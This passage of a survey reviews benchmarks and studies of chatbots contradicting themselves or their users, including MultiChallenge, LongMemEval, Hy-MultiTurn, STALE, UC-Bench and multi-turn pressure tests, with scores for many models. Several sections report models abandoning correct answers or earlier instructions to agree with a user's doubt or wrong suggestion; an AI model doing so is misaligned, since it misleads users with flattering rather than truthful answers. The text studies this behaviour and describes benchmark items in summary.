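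Self-contradiction is one of seven kinds of flaw. For example, the assistant might first call something the primary factor and later one of several factors. The instructions told GPT-5.5 to word the second claim differently and not to repeat the first claim just before contradicting it. To find the flaw, a judge has to keep track of how strong the first claim was. A pairwise detector could easily miss it because "one of several factors" is close in meaning to "the primary factor". A method that extracts a list of claims and then compares them would miss it if the extraction step dropped the word "primary".

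GPT-5.5 outlined each conversation and then wrote it. It checked that the outline made sense, that the flaw appeared only where intended, and that the document supported everything else. Of 132 pairs with a planted self-contradiction, 96 passed these checks. Tang and colleagues then removed pairs on which every judge gave the same verdict, pairs that people had found unclear, and the hardest 5% of all pairs, which were the most likely to be mislabelled. This left 652 pairs, 88 of them with a self-contradiction.

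A judge got credit only if it correctly identified the better conversation, the message containing the flaw and the type of flaw. On 94 of the 96 self-contradictions that passed the checks, some of the 21 judges got credit and others did not.

Tang and colleagues rate judges and pairs together on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If a judge has rating J and a pair has rating Q, the judge's chance of getting the pair right is

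P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − J)/400))

A judge rated 400 points above a pair therefore has odds of ten to one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 1,959, followed by GPT-5.5 at 1,867. The small open model gpt-oss-20b scored lowest, at 762.

The main results don't include accuracy on self-contradictions alone, but the ratings allow a rough estimate. Median ratings ranged from 849 for the easiest kind of flaw to 1,525 for the hardest. The second-hardest kind had a median of 1,475, and self-contradiction was not one of the two hardest, so its median should lie between 849 and 1,475. Gemini 3.1 Pro would then have at least a 94% chance of getting a typical self-contradiction completely right, and gpt-oss-20b at most a 38% chance. Some of the weakest judges' failures were in naming the flaw, since they often noticed a problem but called it evasion.

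GPT-5.5's second place is less convincing because the model also wrote and checked the conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a smaller set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on both sets.

Finding a flaw is also easier when a judge is told that exactly one of two conversations is flawed. In a separate test on 100 pairs, judges scored one conversation at a time from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound conversations over four points higher than the flawed ones on average, but the difference was less than one point for the three weakest judges.

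### Have judges caught up with people?

For clear contradictions in short conversations, the best language-model judges have probably reached the level of an individual crowd worker. On Sato and colleagues' data, GPT-5 had a precision of 91.6% and a recall of 86.8%, giving an F1 of 89.1%. The estimated votes in that collection imply that an average worker caught about 83% of the contradictions. The collection leaves out replies that only one worker flagged, so a worker's precision is 100% by construction and the worker's F1 would be about 91%. This comparison favours the workers, since their own votes decided the labels. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, so today's best judges may well do better.

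GPT-5's 89.1% can't be compared directly with the 44.3% agreement between annotators in ordinary conversation, where contradictions are much rarer and the labels less reliable. If GPT-5 made errors at the same rates on the 1,634 ABC-Eval messages, it would score between about 33% and 43%, depending on which kinds of mistake the annotators had made. That is below the annotators' agreement with each other. GPT-5 might do better, because the replies without contradictions in Sato and colleagues' collection were unusually easy to mistake for contradictions. It might also do worse, because the ABC-Eval conversations are much longer.

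None of these studies tested a newer judge on the same messages. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (Petrak, Tran and Gurevych, 2025) came closest. It gave GPT-4o only those ABC-Eval messages that contained an error, and GPT-4o named the right type of error 25–49% of the time.

There is no human score to compare with for subtle contradictions like those in *RankJudge*. People checked whether the planted flaws were clear in a sample of the pairs, but did not take the test themselves. The largest gap is in partner contradictions, for which the only score here is ChatGPT's 18.6% from 2023. The newer tests cover conflicts between a chatbot's own statements.

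## Testing whether a chatbot keeps to what the user told it

Detectors that follow Nie and colleagues' pairwise design cannot find partner contradictions, because they compare a chatbot's new message only with its own earlier ones. Suppose a user says that her son has just started school, and the chatbot replies, "That's a big step!" A few messages later, it tells her that since she has no children, she could save money by travelling in term time. The detector compares this with "That's a big step!" and finds no conflict. The new message conflicts with what the user said, but the detector does not receive the user's messages as input, so even a perfect NLI model would miss the contradiction.

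A detector that compares a chatbot's replies with the user's messages also needs to track who said what. "I have a son" and "I have no children" contradict each other if one person says both, but not if the user says the first and the chatbot says the second. A detector that ignored the speaker would raise a false alarm whenever the chatbot's character differed from the user. Zheng and colleagues' *CDCONV* gives conflicts with the user's words the same label as conflicts with the chatbot's own, so scores on it don't show how well a detector finds conflicts with the user's words specifically.

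Chatbots get the user's facts wrong mainly by confusing roles or forgetting what the user said. If a user says she is a nurse who works nights, a chatbot that later complains about its own night shifts has confused the roles, and one that asks what she does for a living has forgotten.

### Role confusion

Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021), in *Am I Me or You?*, measured role confusion in LIGHT, a fantasy role-playing game. Each speaker plays a named character, such as a thief or a guest, with a written description. The researchers trained BlenderBot on about 8,500 conversations from the game. Crowd workers held 100 conversations with each version of the chatbot and marked the messages in which it mistook its identity. In one failure, the chatbot plays a kitchen helper who has asked a hunter for meat. When the hunter names a price, the chatbot replies that it is "just a poor hunter trying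 to make a living."

| Version | Messages with a mistaken identity | Conversations with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, input of 128 tokens | 6.45% | 35.1% |
| BlenderBot, input of 1,024 tokens | 7.35% | 38.4% |
| 128 tokens, with re-ranking | 5.56% | 34.7% |
| 1,024 tokens, with extra attention to the characters | 4.00% | 23.8% |
| 128 tokens, with both | 2.23% | 14.7% |
| People | 1.34% | 5% |

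The chatbot did no better when its input was lengthened from 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,024, even though the character's description soon dropped out of the shorter input and the longer one had room for everything. Adding a step in which the model processed the characters and setting separately from the conversation before choosing each word helped more.

Shuster and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which character was speaking, and used it to re-rank a chatbot's possible replies. According to the classifier, the best chatbot stayed in character more often than people did (95.2% of messages compared with 92.7%), but crowd workers found more mistakes in the chatbot's messages than in people's. Shuster and colleagues rely on the crowd workers' figures because they had also used the classifier to choose the chatbot's replies, as in Nie and colleagues' re-ranking experiment.

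Role confusion is not always a partner contradiction. Two people can both be hunters, so the kitchen helper's claim conflicts with its own role but not with anything the hunter said. These rates are also weak evidence about chatbots in ordinary use today, because the characters in LIGHT have names and occupations that make a mix-up easy to spot, and BlenderBot is long obsolete. Tests of recent assistants have concentrated on forgetting.

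### Planting a fact

In most of these tests, the user mentions a fact, many other messages follow, and the user ends with a request that the chatbot can answer well only if it takes the fact into account.

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) has 273 test conversations, 113 of which test what the paper calls inference memory. In one, a user looking for a restaurant mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes to bake for her. In all of these conversations, the user's final request never asks about the earlier fact directly, because that would remind the assistant of it.

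Language models wrote the first drafts of the test conversations. One model planned a conversation likely to cause a mistake, a second played the user, and a third, drawn at random from six leading models of 2024, played the assistant. The planner revised its plan after each reply, and the researchers discarded the conversation if the assistant never failed. People then edited the drafts and kept only those on which at least three of the six models failed.

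To score a reply, a judge model answers a yes/no question written for that conversation, such as whether any of the recipes contains nuts. The judge sees only the reply, so it doesn't have to find the allergy in the conversation. On inference memory, its verdicts matched those of human raters 94.6% of the time. Judges that read the whole conversation without a specific question matched the raters only 37.5% of the time, probably because they missed the same facts as the assistants. The six assistants passed only about 21% of these tests on average, so a judge that passed every reply would have matched the raters only that often.

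The first scores ranged from 5% for GPT-4o to 42% for o1-preview. They were low partly by design, because each test was one that at least three of the six models had failed, so the six models' average couldn't exceed 50%. Newer models, which weren't used to select the tests, score much higher. Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran (2026) report in *MultiChallenge Update* that Gemini 3 Pro scored 82% on inference memory and several other models scored over 70%, although they had also changed the judge and revised 54 of the tests.

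Gemini 3 Pro scored 66% across all four parts of *MultiChallenge* and 82% on the inference memory part. Scale Labs, which runs the leaderboard, now lists totals of 82% for GPT 6.1 Sol and 79% for Gemini 4 Argon, so these newer models have probably passed Gemini 3 Pro's score on inference memory.

### Burying it deeper

The conversations in *MultiChallenge* average only five turns and about 1,200 words. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) hides its facts in about 50 separate chats, or roughly 115,000 tokens, and a longer version has 500.

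Human experts wrote the 500 questions and the facts needed to answer them. Language models then simulated chats in which the user reveals each fact indirectly, for instance by mentioning a newly bought car while asking about car insurance. People edited these chats, and the researchers scattered them among unrelated ones. The test also includes 30 questions about things the user never said, and the assistant should answer these by saying it doesn't know.

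In 2024, GPT-4o answered 87% of the 500 questions correctly when it saw only the relevant chats, but 61% when it had to read the whole history. Systems that store the history and retrieve relevant parts of it have since closed most of this gap. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports scores between 92.2% and 95.6% for one such system with eight language models, and *MemStrata* (2026) reports 95% with a 27-billion-parameter model running locally.

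Most *LongMemEval* questions are directly about the hidden fact, so the system can use the question to search for it. But a user who asks for dessert recipes may not repeat an allergy they mentioned earlier. High scores on *LongMemEval* therefore don't show that an assistant will bring up a relevant fact without being asked about it.

*DyadMem* (2026) suggests that deciding what to remember is a large part of the difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96% on the paper's questions in the "gold memory" condition but 70% in the "full pipeline" condition, which also depends on the model's own record of the conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85% and 42%, respectively.

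Facts that the user only implies are harder for chatbots than facts the user states. *M3Exam* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests memory of conversations that include photographs and documents. On questions that depend on a fact the conversation implies but never states, such as that the user is a parent, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69%. Both scored over 94% on questions that required them to judge a factual claim.

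### One item worked through

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese-language test with 209 tasks, 34 of which concern a hidden fact about the user. These tasks combine a long conversation with a request that gives no hint of the fact.

In one of these tasks, the user complains in their second message about cat hair all over the couch. About forty messages on skincare, television and yoga follow. In message 45, the user asks for ten attractive, long-blooming flowers for the living room and bedroom, and mentions lilies, which can kill cats, and roses as examples.

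To reply well, the assistant has to connect the cat hair with a cat in the home, know which flowers are poisonous to cats, and check the whole list for them. Removing only the lilies is not enough, because tulips and hyacinths are dangerous too.

The score is

score = g × (weight of the items satisfied) / (total weight of the items)

where g is 1 if the list contains no flower that is toxic to cats, and 0 otherwise. The items give credit for warning the user and for suggesting safe alternatives. Suppose the warning has a weight of 3 and the alternatives a weight of 2:

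| Reply | g | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends lilies and roses | 0 | 0% |
| Warns about lilies but recommends tulips | 0 | 0% |
| Lists ten safe flowers without mentioning the cat | 1 | 40% |
| Warns about lilies and lists ten safe flowers | 1 | 100% |

On the hidden-fact tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 68%, Claude Opus 4.7 52% and Grok 4.5 49%. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored lowest, at 19%. With only 34 tasks, the three-point gap between the top two could easily be chance. Ye and colleagues chose the tasks from 64 candidates partly because they were hard, so assistants should fail less often in ordinary use. Step-by-step reasoning raised scores by 13 to 21 points in the five models tested both with and without it.

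Narrow questions also make the scoring more reliable. The three judge models in Ye and colleagues' study had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 across all the tasks they judged, roughly twice what Sato and colleagues' annotators reached on contradictions. Models may agree for reasons that people don't share, but checking whether a list includes tulips requires little interpretation.

### Why a failure is not always a contradiction

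If a user says they have a cat and the assistant recommends lilies, which are poisonous to cats, the advice is dangerous. It is not a contradiction by the definition used here, because the assistant hasn't denied that the user has a cat. "Since you have no pets, try lilies" would be a partner contradiction. Asking whether the user has any pets is a borderline case, which some annotators would count because it shows that the assistant has forgotten the cat.

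Recommending lilies arguably implies that they suit the user's home, which conflicts with having a cat. But the conflict depends on lilies being poisonous to cats, which neither speaker has mentioned. An assistant that recalled the cat but lacked this fact would make the same recommendation out of ignorance. In one pet-safety task, Grok 4.5 recalled both the cat and the danger of lilies but still recommended other toxic flowers. If all these cases count as contradictions, so does almost any advice that doesn't suit the user.

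The failure rate on a planted-fact test therefore combines contradictions with failures caused by forgetting, ignorance and carelessness. The scoring treats a reply that denies the fact the same as one that ignores it. A reply can also pass while contradicting the user about something else. For example, a reply that gives the man with the allergic girlfriend nut-free recipes "for your wife" still passes, because the test only checks for nuts.

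### When the user's facts change

An assistant should not assume that everything a user has said is still true. If a user who lived in Bristol says she has moved to Cardiff, the assistant should use the new location without comment. *LongMemEval* includes questions whose correct answer depends on the most recent information the user gave.

*PreCoMem* (2026), a memory system for chatbots, distinguishes such updates from corrections. After an update, the system archives the old fact, which was true at the time and may still be needed if the user asks where she used to live. After a correction, it gives the old fact less weight because it was never true.

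Even when the user announces each change, a chatbot can lose track if there are many. In one *Hy-MultiTurn* task, the user sets a subscription price at 99, lowers it to 79, raises it to 129 and then returns it to 99, while also changing the annual discount. On tasks like this, Grok 4.5 scored 90%, GPT-5.5 85% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 54%. Ye and colleagues found that Gemini's earlier replies kept outdated values in the conversation, where they interfered with its use of the newer ones. An assistant can therefore contradict the user by staying consistent with its own earlier messages.

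Other changes are never announced. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, give the example of a user who says that he cycles to work every day, and months later mentions that he broke his leg playing basketball. A program that looks for announced changes, such as Shil and Samui's, would miss this because the second message doesn't mention cycling. Chao and colleagues built 400 such cases, buried them in histories of up to 150,000 tokens, and tested each in three ways:

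- Asking directly whether the user still cycles to work.
- Making a request that assumes he does, such as a maintenance plan for the bike he rides every day.
- Asking for a commuting plan, without mentioning the bike or the leg.

The best model tested was right only 55.2% of the time. Models often found the newer information but didn't act on it, and they tended to accept outdated assumptions in the user's request.

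Some of the expected answers are debatable, however. In another of the paper's examples, a user who has talked about getting used to life in Portland later reports finding a bark scorpion in a boot and says the dry heat drove it indoors. Chao and colleagues take this to mean that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user could be on holiday, so it would be more sensible for the chatbot to ask than to assume a move.

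### Conflicts the user has not noticed

Sometimes a user makes two conflicting requests without withdrawing either. The assistant should usually point out the conflict and ask which to follow, at least when a wrong guess would have serious consequences. Detecting partner contradictions is similarly difficult, because a detector has to identify which of the user's statements still hold before it can check whether a reply conflicts with them.

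Wang and colleagues tested whether assistants notice when a user's requests conflict. In their example, a user asks for help planning a trip with his wife and children, then adds a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. He may have forgotten about the children or booked a babysitter. The researchers' benchmark, UC-Bench, has 300 conversations based on real chats with assistants. In 127 of them, the user's latest message conflicts with an earlier requirement without openly changing it. The rest contain either an open change or no conflict.

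The researchers first gave 16 models 60 of the conflicting conversations and let them reply normally. On average, the models recognised the conflict in 20% of cases. Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7 Max did best at 32%, while GPT-5.5 scored 30% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 28%. The models mostly did what the latest message asked. Forgetting over a long conversation can't explain the result, because these conversations averaged fewer than three turns.

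Wang and colleagues then asked the models to classify each user message as a conflict, an open change or neither. The average share of conflicts they identified rose only to 25%. Kimi K2.6 improved to 53%, but five of the 16 models did worse than before, including GPT-5.5, which fell to 12%. A model can evidently mention a problem in its reply without classifying it as a conflict, so some of these misses may reflect different definitions of a conflict.

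Training on about 2,500 synthetic examples raised the share of conflicts that Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, identified on the full benchmark from 13% to 84%. Claude Opus 4.8, without this training, identified 43%. Since a small model could learn the task from so few examples, the larger models may have missed conflicts more because they lacked a clear definition of what the annotators counted as a conflict than because they were unable to detect them.

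Wang and colleagues suggest using a model like this to check each message before the assistant replies. But 42% of the conversations in UC-Bench contain an unannounced conflict. The share is presumably far lower in ordinary use, so users would have to answer more unnecessary questions than the benchmark results suggest.

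## Scripted tests of current assistants

The chatbots that Finch and colleagues studied contradicted themselves in casual conversation, with no encouragement from the user. Tests of 2025 and 2026 assistants seldom measure this. Instead, researchers write the user's messages in advance, often including one that pushes the assistant to drop something it said earlier, and check how the assistant replies. Such tests are easy to repeat on new models, but many count changes of position that are not contradictions.

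### Three ways to change an answer

Suppose an assistant tells a user that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1067. She replies that her textbook gives 1066, and the assistant apologises and agrees. The correction is warranted, and an assistant that refused to make it would be worse.

Suppose the assistant correctly says 1066. The user asks "Are you sure?", and the assistant apologises and changes its answer to 1067 without a reason. The new answer is wrong, but the assistant has withdrawn the old one, so the user knows that it no longer stands by both answers.

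In the third case, the assistant says 1066 and the user doesn't question it. Ten messages later, the user asks how many years passed between the battle and the Domesday Book of 1086. The assistant answers 19, saying the battle was in 1067. This unacknowledged reversal is the only one of the three cases that is clearly a self-contradiction. If the user has forgotten the first date, she has no sign that anything changed.

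Some replies only imply a correction. If the assistant answers "Are you sure?" with just "It was 1067", the timing suggests that it has withdrawn the earlier date, but it hasn't said so. A test that records only which multiple-choice option the model picked can't distinguish such a reply from an open correction.

### Self-coherence in *MultiChallenge*

*MultiChallenge*, the benchmark with the nut allergy test, has 50 conversations out of 273 in a category called self-coherence. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues designed this category to catch assistants that abandon their earlier replies to agree with the user. In one conversation, the assistant's instructions for setting up an e-reader tell the user to connect it to wifi and then register it. Later the user says that it is connected and asks whether choosing a book is all that remains. Most of the leading models agreed, although the earlier instructions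 put registration next.

An assistant that answers "yes" here reverses its earlier instructions without acknowledging the conflict. The user has made a mistaken assumption but has not challenged anything. An assistant that said registration could wait would at least have explained the change.

People took an average of 74 minutes to edit each model-written draft and 154 minutes to write a conversation from scratch, which helps explain why the category is small. On self-coherence, the judge given a yes/no question agreed with human raters 94% of the time, compared with 31% for judges that read the whole conversation and applied general criteria.

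These were the first results, as scored by people:

| Model | Self-coherence tests passed |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% |
| o1-preview | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25% |
| Mistral Large | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14% |

The percentages fit a total of 44 conversations, so people may not have scored all 50. If so, Claude led o1-preview by five conversations, which could easily be due to chance. How the researchers selected the tests also kept these scores low, as it did for inference memory.

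Newer models do better, but it is hard to say by how much. In their March 2026 update, Gupta and colleagues describe self-coherence as one of two categories that remain "stubbornly difficult". They give its scores only as a distribution across models, but report that each of the top ten models scored above about 38.5%, a level that only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached in the first results. Some of the rise may come from the new judge and the 54 revised tests.

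The newest totals, such as GPT 6.1 Sol's 82%, come without category scores. In the original paper, the total was the unweighted average of the four category scores. If Scale Labs still calculates it that way, a model with a total of 82% could have a self-coherence score anywhere from 28% to 100%. For example, if GPT 6.1 Sol scored 90% in each of the other three categories, its self-coherence score would be 58%.

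### Challenging a correct answer

Other tests start from a question with a known answer and press the model to change its answer. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine models that reason step by step before replying. Whenever a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, it faced eight challenges in random order, including "Are you sure?", an insult, an appeal to what most people think, and a suggestion of a particular wrong answer.

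The published counts fit a set of 700 questions and give these results:

| Model | Correct at first | Changed at least once | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 347 | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 260 | 40% |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 128 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 103 | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 647 | 92 | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 76 | 13% |
| Grok 3 | 597 | 39 | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 33 | 6% |
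| gpt-oss-120b | 621 | 30 | 5% |

Some newer models were less consistent than older ones. GPT-5.2 changed its answers about twice as often as GPT-5.1, and Grok 4.1 about twice as often as Grok 3. Claude 4.5 started with the most correct answers and abandoned the largest share of them. In about half of the 347 conversations where it abandoned a correct answer, it later returned to that answer and kept it, but in 94 it went back and forth repeatedly. All nine models now have stronger successors.

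Li and colleagues summarise each sequence of answers with a score that gives more weight to the early ones:

score = s₀ + γs₁ + γ²s₂ + …

Here s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and γ is below ½, so each answer counts for more than all the later ones together. If γ is 0.4, a model that is wrong only in the first of eight answers scores 0.67, and a model that is right only in the first scores 1. The score therefore mostly measures how soon a model gives its first wrong answer. Eight of the nine models, including DeepSeek-R1, scored significantly higher than the older GPT-4o. The exception was Claude 4.5.

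Expressing doubt changed answers about as often as suggesting a specific wrong answer. Answers changed in 1,108 conversations, and 338 of these changes followed either "Are you sure?" or a request to think again. That is an average of 169 for each wording, compared with 155 for the suggested wrong answer. Li and colleagues say that wrong suggestions were the most or second most effective challenge for every model. This fits the results for Grok 4.1, where wrong suggestions account for 44 of the 92 changes, but is hard to reconcile with those for Grok 3, where they account for 2 of 39.

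The challenges followed only correct answers, so a model that never changed an answer would get a perfect score, and a model that corrected a mistake would get no credit for it. Li and colleagues suggest that some models used the extra rounds to recover from errors, since those models were more accurate during the challenges than in their initial answers. But accuracy during the challenges was measured only on questions the model had already got right, while initial accuracy was measured on all questions, so comparing the two can't show that models recovered from errors.

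### When accuracy hides the changes

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, also followed up on wrong answers. They repeated one message, such as "Think again", nine times after each question. On about 3,000 maths problems, the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 41% to 30% at its lowest point. In a control that repeated the question without the message, accuracy varied by less than three percentage points, so the message seems to have caused most of the fall.

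A smaller version of the test used two other models and also reworded the question each time. When the follow-ups began "You are wrong", GPT-4o's score fell from 90% to 84% on general knowledge questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 80% to 50% on maths. All of these models are out of date.

The study's mathematical model explains why accuracy is a poor measure of stability. Let p be the chance that a correct answer becomes wrong in the next round, and q the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct. If these stay constant, accuracy settles at

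long-run accuracy = q / (p + q)

Suppose p is 15%, q is 10%, and a model gets 40 of 100 questions right. In the next round, about 6 correct answers become wrong and 6 wrong answers become correct. Accuracy stays at 40%, its long-run value, although at least 12 answers have changed. On a very hard exam, repeated challenges raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano from about 10% to 12%. He and colleagues think random switching may explain this, since a model that is nearly always wrong has few correct answers to lose when it guesses again.

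### Do models change their minds for good reasons?

To find out whether a model changes its answer for a good reason, a test has to offer it both right and wrong suggestions. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this with clinical questions and 17 models. Fifteen were open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

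In the first part of the study, the model chose between the right answer and one wrong answer. If it chose correctly, the user suggested the remaining wrong answers one at a time, and the model had to keep its choice or switch. Small chances of switching accumulate over repeated suggestions. A model that gets the first choice right 90% of the time and has a 10% chance of accepting each of two further suggestions finishes with the right answer only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9²).

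On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the models' accuracy was 16 points lower on average when they did not see all the options at once. On difficult cases from medical journals, GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3 points, compared with 16.8 for GPT-4o.

The models did worse when every option was wrong and they should have kept answering "None of the above". They lost an average of 32 points on the exam questions. GPT-5.2 lost about 30 points on the journal cases, so it was much better at keeping a diagnosis than at keeping "None of the above" as its answer.

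Guo and colleagues then offered the right answer to models that had rejected a wrong one. Models often switched to right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, which reached 50% in some cases. When such a model switches, the user can infer almost nothing about whether the suggestion is correct. A test that counted only changed answers would not distinguish warranted corrections from baseless ones.

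These three studies measure how firmly models hold an answer, but they don't count unacknowledged reversals. They also prompt the model to reconsider in every round, which few users would do.

### Answers that conflict only as a group

Contradictions can also arise without pressure, when a user asks several questions about the same facts. Suppose an assistant says that Ann's shift is before Ben's, Ben's is before Cara's, and Cara's is before Ann's, all on the same day. Any two of these statements could be true together, but all three can't, so a detector that compares statements two at a time would miss the contradiction.

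In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) built 390 sets of premises, such as schedules and access rules, each with five to eight related questions. For each question, a model had to classify a statement as following from the premises, conflicting with them, or left open by them. A program translated the answers into logic and checked whether they and the premises could all be true together. Without help, the answers passed this check in 56% of cases.

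When the check failed, the program identified a group of conflicting answers and asked the model to revise as few earlier ones as possible. This raised the share to 94%, with little change in accuracy on individual questions. Keeping earlier answers makes sense in a conversation because the user has already read them. But the model may change a correct new answer to fit an old mistake.

The 56% figure is a poor guide to how often assistants contradict themselves in conversation. The models appear to have answered each question without seeing their previous answers. A model also fails the check if one answer conflicts with the premises, even if its answers agree with each other. The study covered only open models.

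### How often people contradict themselves

A model's contradiction rate is easier to interpret when compared with a human rate. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, used 300 excerpts from real meetings and debates. For each excerpt, they gave language models a summary, descriptions of the speakers and the preceding 30 turns, and had them write the next 30 turns for everyone present. The model o4-mini then counted several kinds of problem in the real and simulated versions.

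The researchers also took 25 long conversations between people and chatbots, and had GPT-4.1 play the user. In these, they counted problems only in the user's messages. The table gives averages for each 30-turn continuation:

| | Contradictions | Misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|
| People in meetings and debates | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 playing them | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 playing them, after training on human conversations | 0.08 | 0.16 |
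| People chatting with a chatbot | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4.1 playing them | 0 | 0 |

People in meetings and debates therefore contradicted themselves in about 0.6% of their turns. The number of contradictions per continuation ranged from 0.02 in one set of government meetings to 0.64 in meetings about designing a product. People chatting with a chatbot wrote about 15 messages per continuation, so they contradicted themselves in about 3.5% of their messages. That rate is not far below the 5% that Finch and colleagues found for the chatbots of 2020 and 2021, but it is based on only 13 contradictions, some of which may be users changing their minds about what they wanted.

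These counts depend heavily on the judge. Five doctoral students and several models checked 1,080 turns from 36 conversations. The students marked an average of 6 turns as contradictory, o4-mini marked 4, and GPT-5.1 marked 12 or 15, depending on its settings. The conversations in which o4-mini found contradictions had almost no correlation (0.04) with those in which the students did. The students hardly agreed with each other either (0.21), and on misunderstandings their agreement was zero. The totals may be roughly right, but individual verdicts are unreliable.

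The study also tests role-play, because o4-mini was instructed to count conflicts with a speaker's description as contradictions. Judged by o4-mini, GPT-4.1 kept its characters consistent across 9,000 turns. But its task was easier than an assistant's, because it wrote every speaker's lines in the meetings and never had to answer an awkward question from anyone else. Thirty turns is also short for role-play, which can go on for weeks. The line-by-line check in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, described earlier, is stricter.

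### What conversation logs can show

Studies of real conversations avoid the artificial questions of scripted tests. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. Three language models noted signs of trouble in each conversation, and Claude Opus 4.6 used their notes to decide whether the conversation had failed and how. It found a failure in 63% of the conversations. The researchers describe contradiction by the assistant, one of the eight types of failure, as infrequent. It tended to occur alongside confident wrong answers that the user accepted.

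Two features of the study would make contradictions look rarer than they were. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so the assistant had no earlier reply to contradict. And if the user plainly objected to a failure, the conversation received only the label "visible failure", even if the failure was a contradiction.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, applied the same labels to about 27,000 conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 and found a similar mix of failures. They count a self-contradiction only if the assistant doesn't acknowledge the change, which excludes answers it openly withdrew. The newest model in these logs is GPT-4.1-mini.

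To update the first study, the researchers had four newer models, including GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the original requests. The newer models failed much less often, but each wrote only one reply per request, so the comparison can't show whether they would contradict themselves later. Potts and Sudhof know of no comparable public data on today's leading models, and there doesn't appear to be a public count of self-contradictions in recent logs.

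Companies can examine their own logs, but may not count contradictions separately. To check that *Hy-MultiTurn* covered real failures, Ye and colleagues labelled 1,875 conversations with a large Chinese chatbot, chosen because they were likely to contain problems. They found a substantial problem in 1,354, and 643 of these matched one of the benchmark's six kinds of failure, which include using an outdated value and misreading what "it" refers to, but not self-contradiction.

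### Rarer, or harder to notice?

Blatant contradictions have very probably become rarer. ChatGPT already produced far fewer than the other chatbots in Sato and colleagues' collection, and a judge found none in thousands of turns written by a later model. The size of the drop is unknown because nobody has tested 2021 chatbots and 2026 assistants in the same ordinary conversations and had people label the contradictions in both.

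There is weaker evidence that contradictions now occur mainly in longer conversations. *MultiChallenge* found no clear trend in scores as the number of turns increased, but its conversations have at most ten turns. *Hy-MultiTurn* used conversations of 12 to 76 turns, and its best model, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in only 41% of its replies. However, *Hy-MultiTurn* selected difficult tasks and did not test shorter versions of them. It also found that models tracked changing values better when the assistant's earlier replies were removed from the history. Long conversations may therefore be harder for models partly because they contain more of the assistant's own outdated statements.

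The evidence on subtle contradictions has a similar gap. Some judges missed the ones that Tang and colleagues planted for *RankJudge*, so a low count from a weak judge may not mean that such contradictions are rare. A test with planted contradictions also doesn't show how often assistants produce them by accident.

Subtle contradictions could also become a larger share of all contradictions while becoming less common. Suppose blatant contradictions fell from 5% of messages to 0.1%, and subtle ones from 1% to 0.5%. Subtle ones would rise from a sixth of the total to five sixths, even though assistants made them half as often.
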